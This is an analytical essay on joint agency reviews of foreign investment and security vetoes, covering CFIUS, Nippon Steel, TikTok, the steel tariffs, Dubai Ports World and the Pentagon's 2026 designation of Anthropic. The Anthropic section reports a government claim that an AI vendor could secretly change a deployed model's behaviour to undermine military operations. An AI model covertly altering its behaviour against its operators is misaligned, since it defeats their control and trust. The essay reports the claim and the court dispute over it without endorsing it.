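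Events at Granite City partly support the union's fear that Nippon Steel would let mills stand idle. But U.S. Steel had warned before the takeover that it might shut the mill permanently if the sale fell through, so foreign ownership was probably not the cause. The government also may not have needed a golden share to intervene. According to S&P Global, the agreement separately barred the company from closing or idling this mill before 18 June 2027, and an ordinary mitigation agreement could have contained the same promise.

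Nippon Steel has started investing. Davis (2026), in *Japan Attempts to Revive an American Industrial Icon*, describes workers clearing land for a new rolling mill at the Edgar Thomson works near Pittsburgh, a plant that had seemed close to shutting two years earlier. This supports the view of officials who thought the sale would preserve American capacity, although the mill has yet to produce anything.

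The share has also drawn the President into the company's labour relations. The union was due to open contract talks with Nippon Steel in July 2026, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *How has U.S. Steel changed since Nippon took over a year ago?* (2026). Two months later, Noah (2026) argued in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* that the share had put Trump in a difficult position. Because he can keep a mill open, he cannot easily tell its workers that he has no responsibility for their employer's decisions.

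The term that sets out who holds these powers is the hardest to explain on security grounds. According to company filings that PublicSource examined, Trump or someone he chooses holds them for as long as he is President. Under any other President, they pass to the Treasury and Commerce Departments, which may not agree on how to use them.

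## Do joint reviews settle for the least that every agency can accept?

In the Nippon Steel case, most agencies reportedly would have accepted conditions, but a minority opposed the sale on any terms. Critics of joint reviews more often complain of the opposite problem, that agencies agree on safeguards too weak to be worth having. The public record of CFIUS offers some support for both complaints, but most individual cases could be settled only by seeing the agencies' own files.

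### How to recognise a bad compromise

Joint review may have distorted a decision if the safeguards are weaker or stricter than most members wanted, or if the members never decide although most would have accepted the same terms. But an outsider sees only the result. If the Harlan agreement required staff training but no separate server, Commerce might have blocked a server requirement that everyone else wanted, or Defense engineers might have looked at the lens drawings and found nothing that a competitor couldn't already buy.

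To tell whether an agency was persuaded or just gave way, a reader needs each agency's first written position and its reasons for changing it. The process worked if Defense dropped the server because it learned something new about the drawings, but if it did so only because it could not get Commerce to agree, the agencies settled for the least that both could accept.

The buyer also has to sign, so a weak agreement may not be the result of a compromise among the agencies. If the Norwegians refused to pay for a separate server, the agreement would be weak even if every agency had wanted one. The best evidence of a weak compromise would therefore be a safeguard that one member kept out, although most members wanted it and the buyer would have accepted it. The best evidence of an overcautious compromise would be a costly term that one member insisted on and the others thought pointless.

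The length of an agreement is a poor guide to whether agencies settled for the least they could all accept. GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) examined 19 agreements. The four that dealt with supplies to the government all relied on the same two general measures, which required the company to keep making the product and to warn officials of certain changes. Those measures may be enough for that kind of risk. Defense officials told GAO that a complex agreement is not necessarily more effective.

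### What happened to the deals of 2025

CFIUS published its figures for 2025 in August 2026. Companies filed 207 full notices and 140 declarations, a shorter form that the committee assesses in 30 days. The table covers only the full notices.

| Year | Notices | Investigations | Withdrawn | Decided by the President |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 272 | 130 | 74 (27%) | 0 |
| 2022 | 286 | 163 | 88 (31%) | 0 |
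| 2023 | 233 | 128 | 57 (24%) | 0 |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 49 (23%) | 2 |
| 2025 | 207 | 114 | 61 (29%) | 2 |

Most of the withdrawals are not signs of deadlock. Companies filed again in 51 of the 61 cases. CFIUS says it had usually told the companies that their deal posed a risk, and they wanted more time to consider its terms. By then the members had at least agreed on something to propose. A withdrawal can still result from slow agreement among the agencies. If they spend 80 of the 90 days agreeing on a draft, the companies have little time to answer. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) thinks the rise in withdrawals and extensions probably reflects the long government shutdown in late 2025, but the share was even higher in 2022, when there was no shutdown.

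In the other ten withdrawals, the companies abandoned the deal, three times for commercial reasons. In the other seven cases, the committee either could not find safeguards that would resolve its concerns or proposed some that the companies refused. It cleared 15 notices with a mitigation agreement, and the President prohibited two deals. Security concerns therefore clearly decided the outcome of 24 cases, of which 15 ended with an agreement and nine with no deal.

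These figures are evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that the member friendliest to each deal always sets the terms. If that were true, the terms would be mild and companies would seldom abandon deals over them. But the figures do not show whether most members wanted stricter terms in the 15 agreements, or whether the seven abandoned deals were dangerous or merely drew objections from one very cautious agency. They also do not cover dissent in the roughly 130 cases that the committee appears to have cleared without an agreement.

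Lawyers draw different lessons from the same report. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) emphasises that the committee applied safeguards to 12 per cent of notices for the second year running, while abandonments rose. Lawyers at Pillsbury emphasise a fall in mitigation agreements, which they attribute partly to the funding lapses but also consider consistent with the administration's aim of speeding up investment. Both readings can be right because the 12 per cent includes conditions on deals that companies were already abandoning, and the 15 agreements that let a deal go ahead amount to only 7 per cent of notices. The committee may be moving away from compromise towards plain approval or refusal, but two years of small numbers are too little evidence to be sure.

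### Who writes the terms, and who checks them

The lead agency in each case negotiates with the company on terms the committee has approved. By law, the terms must be based on a written risk analysis, and the committee must consider whether officials can verify and monitor them over the long term. Agencies that do not sign the agreement still have influence, because the committee cannot clear a deal while it has unresolved security concerns. Seven agencies signed one or more of the 15 agreements made in 2025.

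The safeguards can be demanding. Those adopted in 2025 included security officers whom the government must approve, limits on sharing technical information, and separate computer networks of the kind Defense wanted for Harlan.

After an agreement is signed, the Treasury names the agencies that will monitor the company, and since 2019 it has always included itself. These agencies can inspect premises, interview staff and read reports from outside auditors, whom the company pays. GAO counted about five active agreements in 2000 and almost 230 in 2022. Defense wanted each of its officers to handle no more than 15, but each had about 27. Energy officials said they sometimes declined to lead on agreements within their expertise because they lacked the staff, and left them to another agency with a comparable interest. Treasury officials thought they should generally visit a company every year,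 but for many agreements they visited about once every three years.

Visits have since become rarer. *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*, a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, gives 79 visits for 2024. CFIUS reports 40 for 2025, when it was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. At that rate, the agencies would take almost six years to visit each company once. At the 2024 pace, they would have made only about nine visits during the 43-day shutdown, so it would not explain most of the drop of 39. Some agreements need few visits or none, but the Treasury had hired more staff partly to make visits more frequent.

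Fines also require the consensus of all the committee's members, although the monitoring agencies can draw up a plan to repair a breach themselves. Officials told GAO that reaching consensus was difficult, delayed enforcement and took up staff time, and they blamed the lack of a written procedure. By October 2023, the committee had announced only two fines for breaking mitigation terms, of $1 million and $750,000, though it had imposed others that it had not yet made public. The need for consensus does not rule out enforcement, since the committee imposed five penalties in 2024. It did not mention any penalties in its account of compliance in 2025.

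Conversely, joint reviews can leave a company bound by terms that most agencies no longer consider necessary, a small-scale example of Scharpf's joint-decision trap. Most agreements have no end date, and officials said that requests to terminate one typically took many months, partly because nobody had settled what evidence was enough or how to resolve disagreements.

The committee has fixed some of this. According to GAO, the members agreed in early 2025 to consider every two years whether to end each agreement, and in June they began twice-yearly meetings on staffing. They ended 23 agreements that year and 25 in 2024, so the new reviews have not yet made an obvious difference. Enforcement has been harder to fix. By April 2025 the Treasury had drafted a procedure for deciding on penalties, but it could not adopt the procedure without the members' consensus.

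Other changes put pressure on the companies. Gibson Dunn's *Proposed Regulations and Recent GAO Report Signal Increased CFIUS Enforcement* describes a 2024 proposal to limit how long companies have to answer a draft agreement and to raise the maximum fine. Both changes took effect that December. They should shorten negotiations when the company is causing the delay, but they don't address disagreement among the agencies.

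### TikTok and the agreement that nobody signed

TikTok is the hardest case to classify, because officials negotiated for about two years and signed nothing. ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, bought the video app Musical.ly in November 2017 and moved most of the app's users to TikTok in August 2018. CFIUS sent ByteDance its first questions in October 2019 and began a formal review on 16 June 2020. In July, ByteDance offered two sets of safeguards. The committee judged both inadequate and referred the case to President Trump on 1 August. Two weeks later, Trump ordered ByteDance to give up TikTok's American operations.

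The long delay came afterwards, according to a sworn declaration of July 2024 by David Newman, a senior Justice Department official, printed in the Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024). ByteDance challenged the order in court, and in February 2021 the court put the case on hold at both sides' request while they negotiated. The referral had ended CFIUS's formal role, so none of its deadlines applied to these talks. The government did not enforce the order in the meantime, so TikTok kept operating by default.

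ByteDance submitted its final proposal in August 2022, having already begun some of the measures voluntarily under the name "Project Texas". A new American subsidiary would run the platform in the United States, and the government would approve its directors and senior managers. The software company Oracle would store Americans' personal data and inspect TikTok's code. The government could fine ByteDance for violations and, in certain circumstances, order a temporary shutdown, which TikTok called a "kill switch".

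Senior officials studied the proposal until February 2023 and concluded that it was not enough. Some data would still go to China, and ByteDance's engineers there would still write the code. ByteDance had put the code at 2 billion lines, and Oracle estimated that reviewing it would take three years even if nobody changed it. Reviewers also could not learn from the code why an employee had chosen to promote a particular video. The kill switch covered only listed violations, and the government could use it only if it learned of a violation in time. Above all, officials did not trust ByteDance to keep its promises if the Chinese government secretly told it to break them.

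TikTok disputed much of this, arguing that Oracle could speed up the review with standard industry methods and that no CFIUS agreement had ever contained a remedy as powerful as the kill switch. In *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit treated these as disagreements of judgement and deferred to the government. The judges accepted that the proposal would have reduced the risk somewhat. Their ruling therefore establishes that officials could lawfully reject the terms, but not that every reasonable official would have.

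By then Congress had passed a law prohibiting the distribution of TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The law was signed in April 2024, more than three and a half years after Trump's order.

### Did shared authority cause the delay?

Some of the delay had causes other than disagreement among agencies. Almost two years went by before CFIUS asked ByteDance any questions, partly because notifying CFIUS is voluntary for most buyers. The formal review was quick, but lawsuits, a pandemic and a new administration that wanted to assess the risk for itself then added to the delay.

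Shared authority better explains part of what followed. Newman writes that everyone involved understood that any agreement would need approval "at very senior levels". ByteDance was bargaining with people who could not commit the government, and after it made its final offer, their superiors took another six months to turn it down. A single department might also have needed its secretary's approval, but it would not have needed other departments to agree.

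It is also possible that no terms would have been adequate as long as ByteDance owned TikTok. Most of the objections would have applied to almost any draft, because they concerned Chinese law, code written in China and a lack of trust. But officials already knew who owned TikTok in 2020, by which time the committee had rejected two proposals, so if ownership was the decisive problem, it is odd that they discussed data storage for two more years. Newman says that ByteDance's concessions gave them reason to think the talks could succeed. Alternatively, some agencies may have wanted an agreement and others a sale, and further talks may have let them put off the choice. Newman's declaration can't settle this, because he wrote it to defend the government in court, parts of it are blacked out, and he describes the "Executive Branch" as if it had a single opinion.

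The later deal over TikTok's ownership also bears on this question. The Supreme Court upheld the statute in January 2025, and Trump, back in office, repeatedly postponed enforcing it while he arranged a sale. In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's American user data and video recommendation algorithm. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the statute's 20 per cent threshold for foreign control, and licenses the algorithm to the venture.

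Oracle's role is much the same as in the 2022 proposal. The main difference is that ByteDance no longer owns most of the business that holds the data. If the new arrangement is safe, adequate terms did exist, but ByteDance would not offer them while TikTok could stay open without a deal. ByteDance gave up control after the statute made closure the default. If the arrangement is not safe, the government settled for less than its officials had once considered necessary, which was to cut the link with Beijing completely. Either way, letting TikTok stay open without a deal probably prolonged the case more than disagreement among the agencies did.

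### Which way compromise leans

Which agency benefits from the need for consensus depends on whether the deal has closed. Before it closes, the most cautious agency has the advantage, because most buyers will not complete the purchase without clearance. If the buyer already owns the business, as ByteDance did, delay leaves the risk in place and favours the agency least worried about it.

The advantage shifts again once the company has signed. The agency least willing to punish the company can block a fine, and the most cautious one can keep old terms in force. An agreement can therefore have strict terms but be loosely enforced and hard to end. Safeguards can also weaken after the agencies have agreed on them, as happened when Commerce removed conditions from export licences.

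The evidence for this pattern is better for the later stages, which auditors have examined, than for the bargaining. Nobody has published a comparison of what each agency first asked for with what the company finally signed. GAO had access to 19 agreements, but it was studying how agencies monitored them. The Treasury had GAO remove even the number of agreements each agency manages from the public version of its report.

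TikTok's lawsuit produced an unusual amount of evidence. The first volume of the *Joint Appendix* reproduces about 100 pages of the draft agreement of August 2022, with some passages removed. Outsiders can use it to judge whether the safeguards were strong enough, but it does not show which agencies would have signed.

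## How can a pretextual security veto be recognised?

Critics also suspect governments of blocking deals for commercial or political reasons and then citing security. As in the Harlan example, an order's wording may not reveal the motive, so outsiders have to infer it from indirect evidence.

### False claims, minor concerns and broad definitions

A security veto is pretextual when the decision was made for another reason. The security claim may be false, as when an official blocks the Harlan sale knowing that the drawings would be useless to a foreign army. The concern may also be real but small. For example, the drawings might need protection that a separate server would provide, but the President uses the risk as legal grounds for a block he wanted anyway.

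An official might also sincerely believe that a country is less secure if it cannot make its own lenses, or if a town that depends on defence work loses its factory. This is a broad definition of security, and an official who defends it openly is not hiding a motive. Critics can object that it makes almost any industry a security matter, as some did when steel supply became the reason for blocking Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel. Evidence about motives will not settle that dispute, because it is about what the law should cover.

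Motives are often mixed, so a useful test is whether officials would have made the same decision without the political or commercial reason. If the President would have blocked the sale even with no rival bidder, the rival's lobbying did not change the decision.

### Five signs and their innocent explanations

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Security agencies do not support the block | They usually know most about the threat | They may overlook risks outside their own work, or favour a deal to please an ally |
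| Officials refused a cheaper safeguard | A smaller step would have met the stated concern | Nobody could check the safeguard, or officials did not trust the company |
| Officials treated similar cases differently | The stated danger was present in both | The cases differ in ways outsiders cannot see |
| Officials traded the restriction for money or concessions | Payment does not make a danger smaller | The concession itself reduces the danger |
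| The timing follows politics | Elections and quarrels do not change the threat | Publicity drew attention to a real risk |

A sign is weaker evidence of pretext if it is also common in honest cases. Suppose one block in five is pretextual, and political timing occurs in 80 per cent of pretextual blocks and 40 per cent of honest ones. Political timing then raises the chance of pretext only from 20 to 33 per cent. If officials also refused a cheaper safeguard, and such refusals are four times as common in pretextual cases, the chance rises to 67 per cent.

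That calculation treats the two signs as independent, but they may have the same cause. A president who takes a position before an election affects the timing and may also discourage officials from negotiating safeguards. The second sign then adds less evidence of pretext than the calculation assumes.

### The steel and aluminium tariffs

Under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, the President can restrict imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department investigates and must consult the Defense Department, but does not need its agreement. The Act also requires officials to consider unemployment and the health of the economy, so Congress itself chose a broad definition of security.

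In January 2018 the US Commerce Department found that steel and aluminium imports threatened national security. It recommended tariffs or quotas, partly to raise steel mills' output from about 73 to 80 per cent of capacity. Defense Secretary James Mattis replied in a memo that is often quoted selectively. He agreed that unfairly traded imports harmed national security. But military needs took only about 3 per cent of American production of each metal, and he did not believe that imports threatened his department's supply. He worried about the effect on allies and preferred tariffs aimed at particular countries. In March President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium from most of the world.

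The memo is weaker evidence of pretext than critics suggest, because Mattis mainly questioned the remedy. The bargaining that followed is better evidence. Trump exempted Canada and Mexico at first, but wrote that they would escape the tariffs only if they signed a new trade agreement. South Korea accepted a limit on its steel exports while renegotiating its own trade agreement with the United States. A limit on steel imports at least serves the tariffs' stated purpose, whereas Canadian concessions on dairy would not. In August Trump doubled the steel tariff on Turkey during a quarrel over an American pastor whom Turkey had detained. He mentioned the fall in Turkey's currency and poor relations with the country when he announced the increase.

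The law is so broad that it is hard to call the original tariffs a pretext, though the case is stronger for their use against Canada, Mexico and Turkey. American judges could do little about either use. The Court of International Trade upheld the law in 2019 but acknowledged that courts could not examine a President's motives or review his findings of fact.

### Dubai Ports World

In 2006 the political pressure came from outside CFIUS, the review body. Dubai Ports World, owned by the government of Dubai, was buying the British company P&O for about $6.8 billion. P&O ran terminals at several American ports, including New York, Baltimore and Miami. Homeland Security officials raised concerns, which the company answered with written commitments, and CFIUS cleared the purchase that January after a 30-day review.

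Members of both parties in Congress then tried to stop the deal, although President George W. Bush threatened to veto any law blocking it. On 8 March a House committee voted 62 to 2 to block the deal. The company gave up the next day and later sold the American terminals to an arm of the insurer AIG.

Most of the signs of pretext were present when members of Congress opposed DP World's 2006 purchase of P&O, which ran terminals at American ports. The security agencies had accepted the deal, and the American navy regularly used a port that DP World ran in Dubai. Companies owned by other foreign governments already had stakes in American terminals. Customs officers and the Coast Guard would have remained responsible for security at the ports. It was also an election year, and a Florida company in a business dispute with P&O had hired a lobbyist to alert Congress.

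But the members who listened did not necessarily share the lobbyist's motive. Many were probably sincere, even if others saw an easy way to look tough. During the review, the Coast Guard had warned of gaps in the intelligence about the company, though it was later satisfied. Many members also thought the law required the longer, 45-day investigation when the buyer was a foreign government, and the committee had skipped it. Because the committee worked in secret, members could not easily tell how carefully it had examined the deal.

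Agreement among the agencies did not protect the deal. Congress could stop it without making a security finding or giving reasons, though the statute requires a President who blocks a purchase to do both.

### Do reviews follow political pressure more generally?

Researchers can use statistics to look for a pattern across many deals. Because the committee's votes are secret, they cannot compare those votes with lobbying or election dates, so they have studied public opposition and related decisions instead.

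*The Political Economy of Inward FDI* (Tingley et al., 2015) examined 569 attempts by Chinese companies to buy American ones between 1999 and 2014. Political opposition was more common in industries with security importance, in industries that were struggling economically, and in those where China restricted American buyers. The finding on struggling industries could reflect a broad definition of security, since a weak industry may be close to disappearing. The finding on Chinese restrictions is harder to explain that way, because those restrictions do not make a purchase in the United States more dangerous. It suggests retaliation or bargaining. However, the study measures political opposition, which CFIUS may ignore.

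In *Economic Nationalism in Mergers and Acquisitions*, Serdar Dinc and Isil Erel studied how European Union governments reacted to large mergers from 1997 to 2006. Governments tended to prefer domestic buyers, especially where far-right parties were strong and the government was weak. Their resistance affected whether deals succeeded and discouraged later foreign bids. The strength of a far-right party has no obvious connection with the danger of a particular merger, so the pattern is good evidence of political influence. But these governments used many tools besides security reviews.

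One estimate of the size of such effects comes from tariffs. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, by Veljko Fotak and colleagues, analyses about 7,000 applications for exemption from Trump's first-term tariffs on Chinese goods. Officials approved about 15 per cent. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's past donations to Republicans raised its chance of approval by about 4 percentage points, and a similar increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by more than 3. Those tariffs were a response to unfair trade practices rather than a security measure, and one agency, the Trade Representative's office, decided the exemptions. A hybrid review body might resist such influence better, or it might give donors more officials to lobby.

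### A dispute with a single department

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February 2026 and gave it three days to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products,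 and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The department had never applied this label to an American company.

The government's case rests mainly on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael argued that a supplier that restricts lawful military uses gives itself a veto over operations. AI models are hard to inspect, so a company that disapproved of an operation might secretly change how its model behaved. Michael also wrote that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He later said that its leaders had expected the department to call them for permission to cross one of the company's limits. He believed the company's criticism in the press had added to the risk by showing that it was hostile.

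Anthropic says the government punished it for that criticism. The company thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. It had no technical way to enforce its terms on the department, and could not change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

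### How well do the signs fit?

The lack of support from security agencies does little to show whether this veto was pretextual, because a security agency made the decision. The department's counterintelligence agency had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after an 18-month check, but that was before the quarrel.

A stronger sign of pretext is that the agency did not consider less drastic safeguards. The department could have just stopped buying Claude. The law it used required Hegseth to conclude that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He said none was, but the judge, Rita Lin, found nothing in the record to show that anyone had considered one. The government argued in court that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, a reason Michael had not given in the memo.

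The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models that are hard to inspect. It can still argue that the danger lay in Anthropic's terms, which set it apart from other suppliers, and that this is why Hegseth offered to drop the threat in return for new terms. But government lawyers later told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. If that was the real fear, signing a new contract would not have removed it. Yet on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

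Lin thought it telling that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks because Hegseth had set the deadline two days before that statement. The punishment could have been a response to the refusal itself or to the publicity, though the dispute had already been in the news for weeks. Lin also found it inconsistent to call a company a threat just after threatening to compel its help as essential to national security. But a department may worry most about a supplier's reliability when it depends on that supplier.

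The scope of the measures is harder to defend. Hegseth's announcement covered contractors' non-military dealings with Anthropic, and the government conceded that no law allowed this. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers described a much narrower ban in court, under which contractors could still use Claude for other work. A fear of sabotaged military software would justify the narrower ban but not the original one. The most likely explanation is therefore that the department had a real objection to depending on a supplier that set conditions, but went further than that objection required in order to make an example of the company.

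### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges under each go to different courts. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on almost every claim on 27 August. Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and given the company no fair chance to respond. The law before that court defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms did not meet that definition.

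Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, that court refused to suspend the designation. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against judicial control of how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

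The majority read this second law as covering what a supplier does, whatever its reasons. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that, on this reading, a supplier can "deny" the use of a system simply by declining to allow it. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant deceptive sabotage. She objected that any contractor able and willing to enforce terms the department found too restrictive would now count as a risk. If the majority is right, pretext will be harder to prove under this law, because an ordinary contract dispute can meet the legal definition of a security risk.

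Different wording explains only part of the conflict. The D.C. Circuit also rejected the free speech and fair procedure claims that Lin had accepted, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Both rulings remained in force, so Anthropic was still a designated risk under one law but not the other. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

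### The National Security Agency and Anthropic's models

While these cases were under way, parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity work. Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of Hegseth's department, began deploying it. Lin saw this as further evidence that the government did not really consider Anthropic a saboteur. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain the collaboration, though it might have replied that a model can be safe for finding software flaws but not for running a military operation.

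By late June, parts of the NSA had lost access to a later version, Mythos 5. The headline of *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) attributes the loss to the White House. Hegseth's designation was probably not the direct cause, since the NSA had started using Mythos after he signed the designation.

The Anthropic case also shows that a pretextual veto can happen without a hybrid review body, since no other agency had a vote on the designation. A joint review might have helped, because officials from other agencies could have asked how Anthropic was supposed to alter a model it could not reach. But it might equally have made no difference. The Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies began dropping Claude within days of Trump posting his order, and their officials would have been under the same pressure on a review committee.

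### Why courts test the procedure but rarely the finding

Lin relied partly on *Ralls v. CFIUS*, a 2014 appeals court ruling. President Obama had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell four wind farm projects in Oregon that were in or near airspace the navy used for training. Ralls argued on appeal that the government had taken its property without a fair hearing. It did not ask the court to decide whether its turbines were dangerous.

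The D.C. Circuit agreed with Ralls. It held that Congress had barred review of the President's decision but had not clearly barred constitutional complaints about how the government reached it. The government therefore owed Ralls notice and a chance to respond to the unclassified evidence. The two sides settled in 2015, so no court ruled on the alleged security risk.

Judges have several reasons to stop there. They cannot easily assess a military threat, the relevant evidence may be secret, and the Constitution gives the President most of the responsibility for defence. A hearing can still correct errors. In Lin's view, Anthropic could readily have dispelled the department's mistaken belief that the company could interfere with installed models. But a government with a hidden motive can hold a fair hearing and still block the deal.

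Courts can examine an agency's reasons more closely when the statute lets them. The law in Lin's case did not bar review, so Lin could compare the department's reasons with its records. A company that the President blocks after a CFIUS review has no opportunity for such a comparison.

Even the right to a hearing has limits. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that Hesai, which the government had listed as a Chinese military company, should have had notice and a chance to reply. Five weeks later, a divided panel of the same court rejected a similar complaint from Anthropic, in a case where the Pentagon had claimed urgency. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

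### When the evidence is secret

Defenders of security reviews reply that a sound veto can look exactly like a pretext. Ralls pointed out that other foreign-made turbines already stood in or near the same airspace. That looks like unequal treatment, but the navy might have known something about this buyer, or about what it was testing nearby, that it could not reveal. Officials might refuse safeguards without explanation for the same reason. Companies and reporters who see only the public record will therefore sometimes accuse honest officials of using a pretext.

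A government's claim that it has stronger evidence it must keep secret is most convincing when the agencies that hold the secrets support the block. The claim is much weaker for Dubai Ports World, because those agencies had cleared the deal. It is also much weaker for the 2018 tariffs, because Mattis had access to military secrets and still doubted that the armed forces would run short of metal. In the California case, the government filed its entire official record on Anthropic in public, so it could not plausibly claim that the record contained stronger, secret evidence.

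People outside the department with security clearances can sometimes check whether a veto is pretextual. The law that Lin applied requires the Defense Secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters and discussed no such measures in them.

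## Who answers when a jointly made decision fails?

Pete Hegseth signed the order that labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so it was clear who had to defend it. When several agencies decide together, there may be no single official who has to defend the decision. Critics say this makes failures hard to punish and also more likely, because officials who do not expect to answer for a mistake take less care to prevent it.

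There are good theoretical reasons to expect this. The longest record for testing it is that of American nuclear weapons, which two departments have managed together for decades, but many of the failures there had other causes.

### The problem of many hands

Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) gave this difficulty its usual name, "the problem of many hands", in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*.

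People usually blame either the person at the top or the whole organisation, and Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility. A leader who "takes responsibility" rarely suffers for it, and the gesture often ends the search for whoever made the mistake. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each of them did.

Thompson would instead ask whether each official did, or failed to do, something that helped cause the harm, and whether that person acted freely and with enough knowledge. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) adds that the answers depend on how one describes the failure.

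In the last version of the Harlan case, the lens design turned up in foreign drones and every agency blamed another. It may be impossible to say which agency caused the leak, but it is easier to say where each fell short. Commerce kept the drawings on a shared server and would not go beyond staff training. Defense monitored the agreement and should have noticed that the training was not working. Defense officials could not have known which engineer would copy the drawings, but ignorance is a weaker excuse than it first seems, because a competent monitor would have expected someone to try.

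The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that people tend to confuse. In a responsibility "void", several people's actions combine to cause a harm for which none of them is responsible. Responsibility is "fragmented" when different people are responsible for different parts of the harm. The Harlan leak looks like a void, but responsibility for it is mostly fragmented, so an investigator with access to the files could make some progress in identifying who is responsible for which part.

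The investigator also has to be willing to identify who was at fault. The commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately blamed no individual, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson argues that this weakened its advice, because readers who wanted to redesign the agencies could not learn from the report which officials had failed to share information, or why. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, whose members were mostly independent experts, came closer to what he wants. It did not assign blame for every error, but it traced the blowout to a series of identifiable mistakes.

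Even a thorough investigation can leave people dissatisfied, because the harm from a disaster may be far greater than all the individual faults that led to it. Thompson therefore wants governments to appoint named overseers to find and fix weak points in an organisation. If the organisation failed again, the overseers would have to explain what they had done. He admits that this solves the problem of many hands by involving more people.

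### Why three agencies may skip a check that one would make

Thompson writes mainly about what happens after a failure. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmstrom studied how sharing the consequences affects people's effort beforehand.

Suppose a failure would bring 90 units of blame, and a check as burdensome as 40 units of blame would prevent it. An agency solely responsible for the decision would do the check, because 40 is less than 90. If three agencies shared the blame equally, each would bear 30. None of them would take on a burden of 40 to avoid 30, so nobody would check, and together they would bear the full 90.

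They could agree to pay about 13 each, which would leave all three better off. Such an agreement is easiest to keep when each agency can see what the others have done. In Holmstrom's model, outsiders see only the team's joint result, so rewards and penalties can depend only on that result.

Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, set out the model. The team's output, worth *x*, depends on everyone's effort, and the members divide all of it among themselves. A member who works harder bears the whole burden of the extra effort but receives only part of what it produces. For all the members to work as hard as they should, each would have to receive the full value of any extra output. Three members would then have to receive a total of 3 for each extra 1 of output, which is impossible if their shares add up to the output. In the same way, an agency that pays for the check avoids only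 a third of the blame that the check prevents.

Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outsider who does not have to make the shares add up. Congress might, for example, cut each agency's budget by 90 after a failure, so that the three lost 270 in total. Each agency would then have as much to lose as a sole owner. But the cuts would also hurt agencies that had done nothing wrong, and Congress might not go through with them if the agencies' work was important. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that this kind of scheme does not generally produce the right effort when members dislike risk. He found that if the penalties do have to add up, the most widely effective scheme is a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one after a bad result, and Congress seems unlikely to choose one agency to spare.

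Giving every agency the full blame also leaves each one unsure whether another will do the check. Each would do it if it were sure that nobody else would, but would rather leave it to the others. If they decide separately, each will check only some of the time. The table shows how often nobody would check in the equilibrium where all the agencies behave alike.

| Agencies | Nobody checks, if they divide the blame | Nobody checks, if each bears all of it |
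|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 79% | 20% |
| 3 | 100% | 30% |
| 9 | 100% | 40% |

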